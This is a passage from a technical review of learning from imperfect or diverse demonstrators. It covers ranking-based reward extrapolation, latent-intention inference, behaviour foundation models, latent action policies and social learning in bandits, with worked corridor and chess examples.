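On Atari games and simulated robots, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. T-REX also tolerated considerable noise in the rankings, and it could learn from a novice's attempts by ranking later ones above earlier ones. However, the rankings for the robot tests came from the true rewards. The method also assumes that whatever separates the better demonstrations from the worse ones remains desirable beyond the best of them. This can fail, for example, when a driver gets faster by cutting corners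 more closely, because cutting them any closer would eventually mean hitting the kerb.

Brown, Goo and Niekum removed the need for a supplied ranking in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator and adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone's actions. It ranks the less noisy trajectories higher and passes the ranking to T-REX. Pan and colleagues point out that this relies on performance getting steadily worse as the noise increases.

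D-REX assumes that adding more noise to a clone of the demonstrator makes its trajectories worse. That is reasonable if the demonstrator does better than random, but a systematic error can make noise improve the trajectories instead. Suppose a demonstrator wants the red coin but always walks right by mistake, towards a green one. Adding noise makes its clone reach red more often, but D-REX would rank those improved trajectories lower and infer that the demonstrator wants green.

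### Correcting near misses

Many human errors are small, such as steering a few degrees too far. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, let the learner correct such errors without a ranking, identity tags or practice in the environment. For each recorded action a, their method considers the set C(s, a) of all actions within a distance Δ of it, any of which the demonstrator might have intended. The loss is

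L = −Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Σₐ′ π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s)

where a′ runs over C(s, a), π is the learner's policy, and π̂ is the same policy restricted to those nearby actions and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The loss is low when the learner confidently chooses one action inside the set, and any action inside will do. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar states, so training favours actions that agree with many recordings at once.

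Suppose three drivers in nearly the same position turn the wheel by 8, 10 and 13 degrees, and Δ is 3 degrees. Any angle from 10 to 11 degrees is within Δ of all three recordings, so the learner can settle on one angle instead of reproducing the variation among the drivers. But if all three drivers steer 2 degrees too far to the right, the loss does not favour the correct angle over the recorded ones.

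Twenty people taught a robot arm to play air hockey by controlling it with a joystick. Across 50 training runs, policies from this method hit the puck significantly more often than policies from cloning and two variants of cloning. One variant was a simplified ILEED without identity tags, so the study doesn't show that the method beats ILEED itself. In simulations, a method that favours the most common actions sometimes did better than this one when demonstrators were usually right but occasionally acted at random. The designer also has to choose Δ, and too large a value made the policy worse than a plain clone.

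### How an imitator can beat every demonstrator

An imitator can outperform all its demonstrators without estimating their skill or extrapolating a reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to predict the next move in records of online chess games, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks saw only each game's moves and result, not the players' ratings, a picture of the board or an explanation of the rules.

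Each network outputs a probability for every possible next move, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1 it samples moves in proportion to their probabilities, while near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move. Near 0, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, higher than those of any player in their training data. At a temperature of 1 they didn't exceed their caps. The network capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

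A small vote shows how this can happen. Suppose three players face three positions with two possible moves each, and each player has a weak spot in a different position. The table gives the chance of playing the better move:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 90% | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| Player B | 90% | 20% | 90% | 67% |
| Player C | 20% | 90% | 90% | 67% |
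| Exact copy of all three | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An exact copy plays each move like a randomly chosen player, so its average score can't exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this in general for players who contribute equally to the data in every position. Playing the most likely move amounts to a majority vote, which removes the errors because the other two players always outvote the one who makes a mistake.

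Voting helps only if the players tend to make mistakes in different positions. If all three were weak in position 3, the imitator would always choose the worse move there and score 67%, the same as each player. If they were all weak in positions 2 and 3, each player would average 43% but the imitator would score only 33%, because it would always make the mistakes that the players make most of the time. With many possible moves, the best one has to be chosen more often than any other single move, even if it doesn't get a majority. ILEED's noise model guarantees this, since uniform errors never favour one wrong action over another.

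The players also need a common objective. Suppose one move in position 1 gives a good chance of winning and the other forces a draw. Player A wants to win, players B and C want a draw, and each plays the move that suits their goal 90% of the time. The winning move makes up only 37% of the records, so the imitator always takes the draw. A learner that wants to win would do much better copying A. Rated chess mostly avoids this problem because nearly everyone is trying to win.

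Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network trained on players rated up to 1500 had too little diversity in the games it learned from. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' moves varied less as the rating cap rose. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, whereas players rated 1500 may share more of their weaknesses. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment tested only three rating caps and didn't vary diversity separately from skill.

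For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, with gains above 5 points in some positions. The improvement therefore came largely from avoiding occasional serious mistakes. Zhang and colleagues caution that this isn't evidence that a network can find solutions beyond human experts, because the best move must already be common in the records.

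### Skilled at something else

A skilled demonstrator with a different goal can look just like an unskilled one with the learner's goal. Suppose a learner wants the red coin and has records of three demonstrators in the corridor. Two step left 95% of the time, and the third steps right 95% of the time. The third may be very good at reaching the green coin, or it may want the red coin and consistently go the wrong way.

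ILEED would learn to go left and give the third demonstrator an expertise of about 0. It would therefore predict that this demonstrator acts at random, although the demonstrator is as consistent as the others. With two green-seekers and one red-seeker, ILEED would learn to go right and ignore the only demonstrator worth copying. A majority vote fails in the same way, because neither method uses the learner's reward. Sagheb and Losey likewise expect their method to settle on one task when demonstrators have different goals.

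LEOS-IL handles this example better. It can separate the left-goers from the right-goers, and the expert's answers then determine which group to imitate. But a green-seeker's low "expertise" would reflect how its goal differs from the expert's, not how skilled it is. Adding a clumsy red-seeker with its own pattern of mistakes would create a third kind of behaviour, which a model with two policies can't represent.

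T-REX also succeeds if the ranking reflects the learner's goal, because trajectories that end at the green coin rank low no matter why the demonstrator went there. D-REX would infer a preference for green in both cases if it were applied to the third demonstrator alone.

The methods that succeed here use information about the objective from outside the records, either a few labels or a ranking. ΨΦ-learning uses the learner's own rewards, so it can give the third demonstrator's policy a low value without determining whether the demonstrator is confused or wants something else.

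The distinction does matter to a learner that wants to help the demonstrator or predict what it will do elsewhere. Swapping the two coins would provide some evidence, because a skilled green-seeker would start walking left, while a red-seeker with a fixed habit of walking right would keep going right and reach the red coin.

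## Unlabelled behaviour with hidden intentions

ITD learning, the pooling methods and the estimates of expertise all need each trajectory to be tagged with its demonstrator. Traffic footage and shared robot logs often lack these tags. Even a correct tag can be misleading, because the same driver may go to work on Monday and to the beach on Saturday. Without reliable tags, the learner has to treat the demonstrator's goal as a latent intention, an unobserved variable that influences a stretch of behaviour.

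### Sorting trajectories by the reward that explains them

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman et al., 2011), an early approach, uses expectation-maximisation (EM) to sort trajectories into groups and infer one reward for each group. The expectation step estimates how likely each trajectory is to belong to each group. The maximisation step refits each group's reward, weighting each trajectory by its probability of belonging to that group.

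Suppose a learner in the corridor has four anonymous recordings, each showing one demonstrator's first step from cell 3 in five separate runs. The learner assumes that the demonstrators come from two groups, one that wants only the red coin and one that wants only the green coin, and that both groups are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It starts by guessing that the groups are equally common and that each group values its coin at 2.4, so the red group goes left 60% of the time and the green group 40%.

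| Recording | Left steps | Right steps | Chance of red group, round 1 | Chance of red group, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 88% | 99.8% |
| B | 4 | 1 | 77% | 98% |
| C | 1 | 4 | 23% | 2% |
| D | 0 | 5 | 12% | 0.2% |

For recording A, the expectation step compares 0.6⁵ with 0.4⁵. The first is 7.6 times as large, which gives the red group a probability of 88%. The maximisation step then computes the red group's weighted share of left steps:

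(0.88 × 5 + 0.77 × 4 + 0.23 × 1 + 0.12 × 0) / 10 = 0.77

An agent goes left 77% of the time if the red coin is worth 7.2 to it, so 7.2 becomes the red group's new reward for that coin. The green group's reward changes in the same way, but in the opposite direction. After a few more rounds, the red group goes left about 90% of the time, and the red coin is worth about 13 to it.

EM has to start with a different reward for each group. If both groups began with the same reward, every recording would fit both equally well and EM would never separate them. The learner also has to choose the number of groups. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids this choice by using a prior that lets the number of groups grow with the data.

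The recordings also have to contain several decisions made with the same intention. If the learner had 20 recordings of one step each, half of them to the left, one group of indifferent agents would explain them exactly as well as two groups with opposite goals. Any method that works without tags must therefore connect decisions in some other way, or manage without knowing what the demonstrators wanted.

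### Recovering who acted

A learner could also try to recover the missing tags. In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, Kang and Narasimhan (2026) test whether this is possible when each episode comes from a single fixed policy.

Kang and Narasimhan's method treats a policy as a function from states to actions, an idea borrowed from networks that store an image as a function from coordinates to colours. All episodes share one network, and each episode has its own code of 64 numbers that adjusts how the network responds. For a new episode, the method freezes the network and searches for the code that best predicts the recorded actions. Kang and Narasimhan then check whether a simple classifier can tell from the codes which policy produced each episode. They use the true identities only for this check.

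The main danger is that a method can tell demonstrators apart by location without learning anything about how they choose. If one demonstrator always appears in cells 1 and 2 and another in cells 4 and 5, a method that relies on location will fail when both start from cell 3. Kang and Narasimhan therefore test the codes in unfamiliar conditions. For Formula 1 drivers, for example, they hold out the Monaco circuit.

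Kang and Narasimhan's method can recover policy identity in some controlled settings, but far from reliably in real ones. On the largest set of recordings from a simulated hopping robot, it identified every policy, while the best competing method identified 76%, though this result comes from only two training runs. With real drivers it was right 19% of the time, against 15% for the best alternative. It did worse than other methods on chess players (50% against 70%) and on people operating robot arms (50% against 100%). Kang and Narasimhan suggest that shortcuts are useful in those data because chess players repeat openings and operators have characteristic movements.

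A method that perfectly separates the policies in these robot data has learned to identify which policy acted, but not the intention behind its behaviour. The standard versions of the data come from policies saved at beginner, intermediate and expert stages of training, which differ in skill but pursue the same task.

### Intention-conditioned value functions

In *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023) use each recorded step to learn about many possible intentions at once, including ones the demonstrator never had. They do not try to infer what the demonstrator wanted.

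The intention-conditioned value function, V(s; s⁺, z), predicts how often an agent that starts in state s and pursues intention z well will visit state s⁺, with later visits discounted. The method gets its intentions from the data by treating recorded states as goals. If the intention is to reach cell 1 of the corridor, the values from cell 3 are that cell's entries in Dayan's successor representation for the leftward policy.

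Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, write the training loss as

E [ |τ − 1{Δ < 0}| (1{s = s⁺} + γV(s′; s⁺, z) − V(s; s⁺, z))² ]

Here 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The squared part is an ordinary temporal difference error. The factor in front weights each step by whether it helped the intention z, as measured by Δ, which is the reward for z plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Steps with a positive Δ get weight τ and the rest get 1 − τ.

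Suppose τ = 0.9, the intention is to reach cell 1, and its current estimated values are 0.9 at cell 2, 0.7 at cell 3 and 0.6 at cell 4. A recorded move from cell 3 to cell 2 has Δ = 0.81 − 0.7 = 0.11, so it gets weight 0.9. A move from cell 3 to cell 4 has Δ = 0.54 − 0.7 = −0.16, so it gets weight 0.1. If the intention were instead to reach cell 5, the second move would get the larger weight.

The loss contains no actions. The learner only needs to observe helpful state changes, so it can use video of other agents. These agents needn't be skilled, as long as they made the useful moves at some point. However, without actions the learner can't distinguish a good decision from good luck. If a car skids into the correct lane once in a hundred attempts, the loss gives that step a high weight, though no driver could repeat it at will.

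Stojanovic and Proutiere note that Ghosh and colleagues use the values only to learn a useful description of states, and then apply a separate offline reinforcement learning algorithm to learn how to act.

### Intention-conditioned flow occupancy models

*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (Zheng, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents InFOM, a method that infers an intention from each piece of behaviour. InFOM first trains on unlabelled recordings made by many users with different tasks, then uses a second dataset with rewards to learn a policy for one task.

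**Inferring the intention.** InFOM assumes that two consecutive steps, (s, a) and (s′, a′), share the same intention. An encoder reads the second step and produces a code z, a short list of numbers. A second network then predicts which states will follow the first step, given z. Training maximises

E [ log q(s⁺ | s, a, z) ] − λ KL( p(z | s′, a′) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term rewards codes that help to predict the future state s⁺. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes for differing from standard Gaussian noise, which limits how much information z can carry. For example, a car braking before a junction is equally consistent with a left or right turn, but the next movement of the steering wheel shows which, so the code should carry that information. Without z, the model would have to blend the two futures. Hidden goals can also mislead a learner about the effects of actions,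 as a later section explains.

**Predicting future states.** The network q models the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of the agent's state at a random future time. The draw starts at the current state and, at each step, either moves to the next state with probability γ or stops. If γ = 0.9 and a demonstrator walks left from cell 3 to cell 1 and stays there, the draw gives cell 3 with probability 10%, cell 2 with 9% and cell 1 with 81%.

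InFOM generates samples from this distribution by flow matching. It starts with random noise ε and moves it gradually until it becomes a plausible future state x. During training, it picks an intermediate point tx + (1 − t)ε, for a random t between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the velocity x − ε there. If cells were positions on a line, with the noise at 0.5 and the future state at 3, the halfway point would be 1.75 and the correct velocity 2.5. If a driver may go to the harbour or the airport, a flow can produce samples at both. A network trained to predict a single best guess would give the average of the possible futures, which could be a field between them.

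The method doesn't need to see a whole trajectory to learn its distant future. Its loss has two parts:

L = (1 − γ) L_current + γ L_future

The target in L_current is the present state, and the target in L_future is the velocity that an older copy of the network gives for the next step, (s′, a′), with the same z. This is temporal difference learning again, with velocities in place of successor features. It lets the model join pieces of different trajectories that pass through the same states.

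**Choosing among intentions.** For a new task, the learner draws intention codes at random, samples 16 future states for each, and averages their rewards:

Q_z(s, a) = [1 / (1 − γ)] × average of r(s⁺)

GPI would then take the largest value over all the codes. But there are infinitely many codes, and the maximum over a few random ones is unstable and vulnerable to overestimates. InFOM instead trains one network Q with an expectile loss:

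|μ − 1{Q_z < Q}| (Q_z − Q)²

With μ = 0.9, the loss penalises an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. If an action would earn 1 under half of the intentions and 0 under the other half, an estimate of 0.9 minimises the loss, whereas the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The final policy maximises Q, with a cloning term that keeps it close to actions in the reward-labelled data.

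Zheng and colleagues compared InFOM with eight other methods on 36 tasks with simulated robots and four image-based tasks. They report a median 1.8-fold improvement in returns and success rates 36% higher. Much of the advantage came from hard tasks with sparse rewards. On a simulated arm called Jaco, InFOM did about 20 times better than methods that had barely learned anything, while on two easier robots all the methods performed similarly.

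InFOM uses an expectile loss in its policy step. This performed 44% better than ordinary GPI over 32 sampled intentions, with an eighth of the variance, though the comparison covered only two tasks. On the same two tasks, a version without intention codes did clearly worse than InFOM.

These results are good evidence that the codes help a learner find rewards, but weaker evidence that the codes represent what users wanted. Sixteen of the tasks used ExORL, a collection recorded by exploration algorithms that weren't trying to complete the tasks. In a task where a robot arm moves a block, a map of the codes showed separate clusters for picking the block up and putting it down, which are stages of one plan. The encoder receives only one step, so it can't easily tell two plans apart while they require the same movements. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consecutive steps may not capture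 the intention behind a whole trajectory.

### Policies for a whole family of rewards

InFOM bases its predictions on the behaviour in the data. A behaviour foundation model follows the demonstrators' behaviour less closely. It uses their records to learn how the environment works, and trains a policy for every reward in a large family before anyone has chosen a task.

A common version is the forward-backward (FB) representation, which Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*. It starts from the successor measure M(s, a, s⁺), the expected discounted number of visits to s⁺ after taking action a in state s. Stojanovic and Proutiere give its factorised form for a policy π_z as

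M(s, a, s⁺) = F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺)

where ρ is how common each state is in the data. The forward network F describes where the policy leads, and the backward network B describes the states it might reach. Multiplying by a reward r and summing over states gives

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s⁺) B(s⁺) r(s⁺) = F(s, a, z) · z_r

The sum z_r is the average of B over the data, weighted by reward. It plays the part of a preference vector.

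During training, the learner repeatedly samples a random vector z, defines π_z as the policy that chooses the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z, and adjusts F and B to predict where π_z leads. When the learner later receives a reward, it computes z_r and runs π_z with z = z_r. This policy already chooses the actions with the highest Q for that reward, so with a perfect factorisation it is optimal without further training.

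In the corridor, B could have one entry for each cell. If each cell made up a fifth of the data and only cell 1 gave a reward of 1, z_r would be (0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the matching policy would go left. In a large environment, B needs far fewer entries than there are cells, so the model can only handle rewards that those entries can express.

FB makes no assumption about the demonstrators' skill or goals, because it doesn't model the reasons for their choices. Data from random behaviour that covers many states may be more useful than data from an expert who always takes the same route. But the policies FB trains may choose actions missing from the data, and Jeen found that estimates for those actions can be far too high. Stojanovic and Proutiere add that a single product of F and B has to capture both the dynamics and every possible reward, which may work better over short distances than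 long ones. They use only ordinary successor measures to derive a formula for following one policy to a subgoal and then switching to another policy. In their experiments, planning with subgoals improved on FB without them.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, question whether the features need such a complicated training procedure. Their method, RLDP, learns features by predicting the features of the next few states from the recorded actions, so feature training avoids guesses about unrecorded actions. It then keeps the features fixed while it trains the policies.

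As with learned successor features, the features can become uninformative. Jajoo and colleagues found that the features of different states grew more alike during training, so they added a penalty that pushes features toward being uncorrelated. Their method was competitive with FB and similar methods on most of 16 tasks, but it scored 493 against FB's 977 on making a walking robot flip. It did better than the other methods on five of six tasks with narrower data, where those methods had to extrapolate to more unrecorded actions.

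Like the features in Lee and colleagues' method, these can include things that no demonstrator cared about. This makes them less useful for explaining behaviour, but it may help a learner whose future goal is unknown.

### Selecting a policy with rewards

Researchers usually compute z_r from a large set of states with known rewards, often 50,000 states. Rupf and colleagues instead collect the rewards while the learner acts.

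After each reward, the method updates its estimate of the preference vector and a region around it that probably contains the true one. It then follows the policy with the highest predicted return under the most favourable vector in that region. If a learner in the corridor has learned that red gives a reward of 0.2 but has never reached green, green might still give a large reward, so the learner goes there to check. The learner explores less as the region shrinks.

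On three simulated robots with four tasks each, this method took five episodes, or about 5,000 steps, to match the policy chosen with 50,000 labelled states. A version that gave old rewards less weight could adapt when a walking robot's target speed changed during a run. Rupf and colleagues prove that the total loss over n episodes grows no faster than about d√n for d features, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features and a reward that the features can express exactly.

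### Selecting a policy with a demonstration

The learner can also use a demonstration to choose a policy from the family, and so imitate the demonstrator without further training. One FB rule sums B over the states in the demonstration and uses the total as z. In effect, this assumes that the demonstrator prefers the states where it spends its time.

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, show with a two-state example that this can select the wrong policy even if the model is otherwise perfect. An agent starts in state 1. One action keeps it there. The other moves it to state 2 half the time, and it then stays in state 2 forever. A demonstrator who wants state 2 keeps trying to get there. Its discounted share of time in state 1 is

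(1 − γ) / (1 − γ/2)

With γ = 0.5 this is two thirds. The rule therefore gives state 1 the higher reward, and the policy it selects never leaves.

The rule fails whenever the discount factor γ is below 1/(1 + p), where p is the probability that each attempt to reach the goal succeeds. This threshold is 2/3 in the example above, and most experiments use a discount factor close to 1. But the threshold rises as the goal gets harder to reach. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the rule fails for any discount factor up to about 0.99. Under this rule, a driver who spends most of a trip queueing for a ferry would seem to enjoy queueing.

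Wantlin and colleagues correct this by accounting for difficulty. Their method, CIRL, assumes that the demonstrator wants to reach a single goal state g, and rates each goal by

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) exp( Σ r_g(s, a) − log Z_g )

Z_g is large for goals that many trajectories would satisfy anyway. Subtracting log Z_g makes a demonstration count as stronger evidence for a goal that few trajectories would reach by accident.

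Z_g is hard to compute, so the learner practises instead. It repeatedly chooses a rarely visited state as its goal and tries to reach it, then trains a network to infer the goal from the resulting trajectory. The practice data automatically reflect which goals are difficult. Given a demonstration, the learner infers the goal with this network and runs its own policy for reaching it.

CIRL imitated experts better than FB on a simulated ant, a reaching arm and a pushing arm. FB still did worse when given the goal CIRL had inferred, so goal inference explains only part of the gap, and CIRL's policies for reaching goals were apparently better too. Each policy came from a single training run, so the size of the lead is uncertain. In a further test, Wantlin and colleagues expanded the goals to include speeds as well as positions, and the ant then imitated running, jumping and flipping.

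The network learns from the learner's own attempts, so it interprets a demonstrator's behaviour as if the demonstrator acted like the learner. It could misread a demonstrator who makes different mistakes. A single goal state also can't describe a demonstrator who wants the red coin and would avoid the green one on the way.

### When the actions are missing and the behaviour is poor

InFOM, FB and CIRL need recorded actions at some stage of training. When video lacks these, a learner can create its own action labels. A latent action model takes two consecutive states and produces a code for the change between them, and a second network predicts the next state from the current state and the code. A decoder then learns to turn codes into movements, using a small set of recordings with real actions. The code, or latent action, describes what happened in one step and is distinct from a latent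 intention, which describes what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

Most such systems clone the codes, so they also copy bad behaviour. Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, ask when a learner can improve on it, and find three obstacles:

- A change that is possible in one state may be impossible in another. When they tried codes from one state of a block-moving task in other states, a search failed to find a close physical match 73% of the time.
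- The average of two possible changes may be impossible. A car can pass an obstacle on either side, but not through the middle.
- Different movements can have the same effect and so share a code. If one uses more fuel, the learner can't see the difference.

When ordinary offline reinforcement learning searches for high-value codes, it may choose changes that no movement can produce, so it runs into the first two obstacles. Ki and colleagues prove that improvements carry over to the real world under four conditions: the learner uses only codes observed in the current state, each code has one outcome in that state, the decoder is exact, and the dynamics are deterministic. The third obstacle disappears if rewards depend only on the states before and after each step.

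Their method, LAPIS, follows these conditions by favouring observed codes with high values for reaching a goal. It chooses among them with a flow model, which can represent both ways around the obstacle. When 5% of the data had real action labels, LAPIS had the highest success rate of the latent-action methods on all five image-based manipulation tasks. With 1%, it remained effective while most competing methods largely failed. The deterministic condition is a serious restriction for driving, because the same brake pressure may stop a car on dry tarmac but not on ice.

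### How these methods compare with ITD learning

The table compares what each method needs from the demonstrators and what the learner gets.

| Method | Assumption about the demonstrators | What it recovers | Explicit reward for the demonstrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITD learning | Soft-optimal, with correct tags | Shared reward features, plus preferences and successor features for each demonstrator | Yes, up to scale and shaping |
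| Groups found by EM | Soft-optimal, one goal per trajectory | Groups of trajectories | Yes, one per group |
| Policy codes | One fixed policy per episode | Which episodes share a policy | No |
| Intention-conditioned values | Useful changes of state appear somewhere | Values for many possible goals | No |
| InFOM | Same intention in consecutive steps | Likely future states for each intention code | No |
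| FB | Good coverage of states and actions | Policies for a family of rewards | Only if a demonstration selects the policy, and then unreliably |
| CIRL | Soft-optimal pursuit of one goal state | That goal state | Yes, for reaching it |
| LAPIS | Useful changes of state appear somewhere | Latent actions and a policy for reaching goals | No |

The methods that make no assumption about a demonstrator's skill also don't identify what the demonstrator wanted, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A learner with its own reward can often do without this knowledge, as in ΨΦ-learning.

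The learner loses the information in other agents' preferences. ITD learning found features for coloured coins because the demonstrators treated the colours differently. FB would represent the coins only as well as it needed to predict movement, and much of its representation could go to details that nobody cares about. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice, because Zheng and colleagues, Jajoo and colleagues, and Wantlin and colleagues didn't include ITD learning in their comparisons.

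Another option is to recover tags first and then run ITD learning on them, which Kang and Narasimhan's codes might make possible. Merging two demonstrators under one tag would be a worse mistake than splitting one demonstrator into two. After a split, ITD learning would train an extra set of successor features but could still infer the same preferences for both halves. If the codes merged a red-seeker with a green-seeker, it would infer a single set of preferences that belongs to neither.

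## Learning among agents who act at the same time

Most of the methods described so far learn from finished recordings. A learner that shares an environment with other agents must also decide, while acting, which of them to watch. Those agents may also be responding to one another, so their choices may depend partly on what they expect each other to do.

### Why reinforcement learners ignore experts

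Seeing an expert doesn't automatically help a reinforcement learner. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck et al., 2020) describes a task where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, with a reward only at the goal. A novice may see an expert open the door, which the novice would rarely do by chance. But policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when reward follows them, multiply every update by the novice's own return, so the update is zero if the novice didn't reach the goal in that episode. Q-learning has a similar problem. After many episodes without reward, the novice's estimates of future reward are all near zero, and so is the update target when the door opens, which leaves almost no error to learn from.

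The remedy is to also train the novice's network to predict the next image from the current image and the novice's action. The network predicts badly when an expert does something new, so it has to learn about doors and the expert's behaviour. Unlike ΨΦ-learning, this method doesn't need a record of the expert's actions.

Ndousse and colleagues tested this in a grid with three identical-looking tiles that agents had to visit in a hidden order. An agent earned 1 for the first tile it visited and 1 for each later tile visited in the right order, and lost 1.5 for a wrong tile. Agents changed colour from red to blue as they earned rewards, so a novice could see who was doing well. Without the prediction task, novices trained alone and novices trained beside two experts all learned to stop after the first tile. With it, novices outscored the experts in most of the five runs but failed to learn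 in some.

The successful novices waited while an expert found the order and took the penalties, and then followed it. If every agent waited, nobody would find the order, but the experiments had only one novice at a time.

Novices didn't come to rely on experts when there was no penalty for wrong tiles. Imperfect experts still helped, but novices outscored them in only one run in five. Trained novices could also follow new experts through an unfamiliar maze, even with two randomly moving agents present, and they did better than clones of the original experts. However, one novice that always trained with experts gradually stopped exploring when it was alone. Training it alone in three quarters of its later episodes fixed this, and it then did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

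In these experiments, the novice mostly doesn't have to work out whom to watch, because the experts have the same reward function and the colours show how successful they are. Ndousse and colleagues leave the case of experts with different goals to future work.

### People with different tastes

*Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2024) studied people whose goals were similar but not identical. In groups of four, players had 14 clicks to search an 11-by-11 grid for salt. Each player collected a different salt, and the concentrations of any two salts were correlated at about 0.6. A teammate's best square was therefore usually in a good area, but copying it exactly wouldn't give the highest reward.

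They compared four models of how a player might use this information. One ignores teammates, another copies their choices, and a third adjusts the value of the squares teammates tried. The fourth, social generalisation, treats a teammate's result as a noisier version of the player's own and also applies it to nearby squares. In simulated evolution, where the best scorers seeded each new generation, social generalisation took over every starting population. It was also the best model of the 128 participants in the first experiment, with a probability of about 0.98. When the correlation was only 0.1, the model that ignores teammates fitted people best.

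People still used their teammates' results less than they should have. In the simulations, the best amount of extra noise was about 3.3, while the estimate for participants was about 12.6. When a teammate tries a square in an area the player knows nothing about, the player's estimate for that square moves about 23% of the way toward the teammate's result if the extra noise is 3.3, but only 7% if it is 12.6.

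In a follow-up with 132 people, players scored higher and explored uncertain squares less when they could see their teammates, as watching others partly replaced exploring. In six experiments with 1,941 people, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025, *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*) found that participants adjust how they learn from others according to the rewards they get.

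But Witt and colleagues showed players their teammates' results as well as their choices, and told them that the salts were correlated. A learner who sees demonstrations without rewards has neither kind of help.

### Scoring other agents without seeing their rewards

Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, take away both. They study bandits, which are tasks with a single state and several actions, each giving a random reward with a fixed average. The learner sees which actions the other agents choose but not the rewards they receive. Those agents may be experts, beginners or entirely random, and their goals may differ from the learner's.

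The method starts with two kinds of policy. The learner's own, π_TS, comes from Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the rewards so far. The learner also estimates a policy π̂ᵢ for each other agent i from a moving average of its choices, in which recent choices count more. The method then scores any candidate policy π by its free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics:

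F(i, π) = c KL(π ‖ π_TS) + H(π) + KL(π ‖ π̂ᵢ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far π is from another policy, and H is entropy, a measure of randomness. A policy therefore scores well (a low F) if it fits the learner's own experience, resembles what agent i does and isn't very random. The constant c sets the weight of the learner's experience. The best policy for agent i is

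π̃ᵢ(a) = π_TS(a) π̂ᵢ(a)^(1/c) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = Σₐ π_TS(a) π̂ᵢ(a)^(1/c)

and its free energy is −c log Zᵢ. The learner scores itself in the same way, with π_TS in place of π̂ᵢ. It then follows the policy with the lowest free energy, or simply π_TS if its own score is the lowest.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the learner's experience slightly favours A. With c = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the scores are as follows. (The example leaves out a small uniform component that the method mixes into the estimated policies.)

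| Agent | Chance of choosing A | Z | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator 1 | 90% | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Demonstrator 2 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| The learner | 60% | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The learner follows demonstrator 1 and chooses A about 99% of the time. As in ΨΦ-learning, it doesn't need to know why demonstrator 2 acts differently.

If demonstrator 2 were the only other agent, though, its score would still be better than the learner's own. The learner would then choose B 98% of the time, against its own weak evidence, because the method favours confident agents when the learner is unsure. Poor rewards from B would correct this mistake by raising the learner's own probability of choosing A. Once that probability passed about 63%, the learner would return to its own policy. The published version of ΨΦ-learning lacks this direct correction.

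Mirzaei and colleagues prove that the learner's policy converges to the optimal one for any c between 0 and 1. They add a small constant to every probability, so the learner keeps trying every action and its estimates eventually become accurate. Its Thompson policy then settles on the best action. An expert's policy can score as well only if it also chooses that action, so the learner still acts optimally if it follows that expert.

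The theorem doesn't establish how fast this happens. The paper's abstract also claims logarithmic regret, meaning the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. But if the learner acts on the adjusted probabilities, as the proof assumes, it keeps choosing bad actions a small fixed share of the time, so its regret would eventually grow in proportion to the number of trials.

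The main experiments used ten actions with average rewards from 0.05 to 0.9, over 2,000 trials and about 500 runs. They compared the new method with Thompson sampling alone and with two earlier social methods, OUCB and TUCB, which assume that the average observed agent picks the best action more often than chance. When the only other agent was random or always chose the worst action, the new method soon did about as well as Thompson sampling, while TUCB did badly. TUCB tended to do better when the other agent always chose the best action, since trusting that agent was then the right policy.

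The method also outperformed Thompson sampling when it watched a single learner that was no better than Thompson sampling on average, because in some runs the other learner found the best action first and the method could take advantage of this. It could also find the one useful agent in a group where three others always chose the worst action and two acted randomly. In another test, one agent started out perfect and became random over 1,000 trials while another did the reverse, and the method switched between them.

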